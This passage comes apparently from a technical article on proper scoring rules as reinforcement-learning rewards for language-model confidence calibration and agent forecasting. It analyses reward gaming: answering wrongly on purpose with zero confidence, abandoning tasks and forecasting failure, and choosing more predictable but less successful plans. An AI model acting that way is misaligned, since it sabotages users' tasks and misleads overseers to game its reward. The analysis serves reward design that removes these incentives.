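The table gives the test results. Each model made five forecasts per question. Lower is better for log loss, Brier score and calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

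| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

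All five rewards improved on the original model. The event happened in 28.5 per cent of the test questions, so always forecasting 0.285 would give a Brier score of 0.204. The differences among the first four rewards are too small to establish from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the models trained on the log score had lower average log loss (0.513 against 0.524), lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066) and even a lower average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The Brier scores of individual runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the difference in average Brier score is well within the variation between runs.

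Beta(8,8) did clearly worse, probably because most of the events were improbable and this score gives almost no weight to errors at low probabilities. Forecasting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.1 raises the expected loss by less than a millionth, while forecasting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 raises it by 0.014. The model trained on Beta(8,8) also had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained models, and the model trained on the log score had a better Beta(2,8) score than the one trained on Beta(2,8). In this experiment, matching the training reward to the score of interest did not help, in contrast to the results on treatment effects.

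Models with similar scores reached them in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that splits differences in Brier score into bias, information about the outcome and random noise. In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained forecasters had more information, while the log-trained forecasters had less noise and bias. The difference could matter in practice because averaging several forecasts reduces noise but cannot add information that none of them contains.

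The study covers one model and one set of questions, with the same learning rate for every reward. Because the rewards were not rescaled, the scores produced updates of different sizes. For example, if two forecasts are 0.01 and 0.10 and the event happens, their Brier scores differ by 0.17 and their log scores by 2.3. Some of the differences in the results may therefore come from the scale of a score instead of its shape, and separating the two effects would require tuning each reward separately.

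### Scores as rewards for answering questions

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is right, so unlike a forecaster of news events, it can affect what it forecasts.

If the reward is the negative Brier score alone, a calibrated model whose answer has probability p of being right expects a reward of −p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1 and also at p = 0, so the model can earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected total is then

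p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its probability honestly.

Under the log score, the same reward of 1 for a correct answer can favour deliberately wrong answers. The expected total is p − H(p), which is zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong and negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would therefore score higher on average by giving a wrong answer on purpose. If the reward is λ, the expected total is λp − H(p), which increases with p when H′(p) < λ. For the Brier score, H′(p) = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, H′(p) = log((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no fixed λ is large enough for every p. Log loss is unsuitable here because of its severe penalties near zero, the same property that protected users of a forecast from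 false certainty.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Training with the combined reward gave 62.1 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03, while training on correctness alone gave 63.0 per cent and 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the calibration errors were 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with correctness alone. They also trained a separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model was right. It was nearly as well calibrated as the combined-reward model, with errors of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 on the others, but it requires running a second model.

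*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classifies such rewards by whether honest confidence is optimal. A reward for correctness alone is proper but not strictly proper, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. If the model can state only whole percentages, the best report under a strictly proper score is one of the two whole percentages on either side of the true probability.

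We can also treat the model's own distribution over answers as the forecast, without asking it for a confidence. If five possible answers have probabilities 0.65, 0.20, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 of being correct, a reward for correctness is highest when the model always gives the first. A strictly proper score is highest when the model gives each answer as often as it is correct. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) examines Brier and power scores as rewards of this kind, along with an existing objective called MaxRL, which uses groups of G sampled answers. With G = 8, the best distribution under MaxRL is about 0.81 and 0.19 on the first two answers and almost nothing on the rest. With G = 64 it is close to the true one. These optima match those of the series

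−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

when we cut it off after G − 1 terms. The full series is strictly proper, but the truncated one gives too little penalty for neglecting rare answers.

### When the forecaster can change the outcome

The definition of properness holds Q fixed while the forecast P varies. If the forecaster can also influence Q, the inequality S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) still holds for each Q. But an honest forecast has expected loss H(Q), which depends on Q, so a forecaster whose pay depends only on this loss gains by making the outcome more predictable.

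*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) considers an agent that uses tools and states, at each step of a task, the probability that it will eventually succeed. The paper proves that a weighted sum of strictly proper scores over the steps is strictly proper for the whole sequence of probabilities, if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. Scoring the average of the forecasts instead can reward exaggeration. If an agent's true probability is 0.5 at the first step and then becomes 0.7 or 0.3, honest forecasts average 0.6 or 0.4. By exaggerating to 0.9 or 0.1 at the second step, the agent brings the average to exactly 0.7 or 0.3 and gets a better expected score.

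Raghu and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on 201 customer-service tasks. Its stated confidences clustered between 0.9 and 1, and their total log score was 5.66 nats worse than a constant forecast's, where the constant was the overall success rate. Recalibration improved the score by 5.67 nats but changed the AUC by only 0.01. The recalibrated forecasts were barely better than the constant, so the model's confidences carried little information about which tasks it would complete.

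Their theorem defines the true probability under a fixed evaluation policy, meaning the agent does not change how it acts in response to the score. This is reasonable for evaluation, but if the same score becomes the training reward, the agent can change its behaviour as well as its forecasts. Under the Brier score, an agent with a 70 per cent chance of success expects a loss of 0.21 if it forecasts honestly, but it can reduce this to zero by abandoning the task and forecasting failure.

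Adding a reward for success, as Damani and colleagues do, removes this incentive to fail on purpose, but an agent that learns something before it states its confidence may still favour a plan because its outcome is easier to forecast. Suppose one plan succeeds 60 per cent of the time and reveals nothing along the way. Another soon reveals whether its chance of success is 95 or 15 per cent, each equally likely, so it succeeds 55 per cent of the time. The expected reward is 0.6² = 0.36 for the first plan and (0.95² + 0.15²)/2 = 0.46 for the second, so the agent would choose the second even though it is less likely to succeed. Reversing that choice would require raising λ, the weight on the reward for success, from 1 to more than about 3.05.

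*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem in another way, by training agents to search for information and then forecast real events, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The agents choose what to search for, but their searches do not change the news, so the score rewards finding useful information. After eight days of training, their Brier scores on 500 test questions were generally better.

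A forecast can also change the outcome through the people who act on it. If a hospital treats every patient whose forecast risk is high, it never observes what would have happened to them without treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies a decision maker who chooses an action using forecasts for each possible action. A proper score can then depend on the forecasts for the other actions only through their effect on which action is chosen, so it cannot be strictly proper for those forecasts.

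The paper gives a score that elicits accurate forecasts for the action taken without distorting the choice of action. It rewards the forecaster according to the decision maker's utility and adds a strictly proper score too small to make a worse action worthwhile. If the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least Δ, the added score must stay within a range set by Δ. The decision maker therefore has to know Δ in advance, and when two actions are nearly equally good, the added score provides almost no incentive to forecast accurately.
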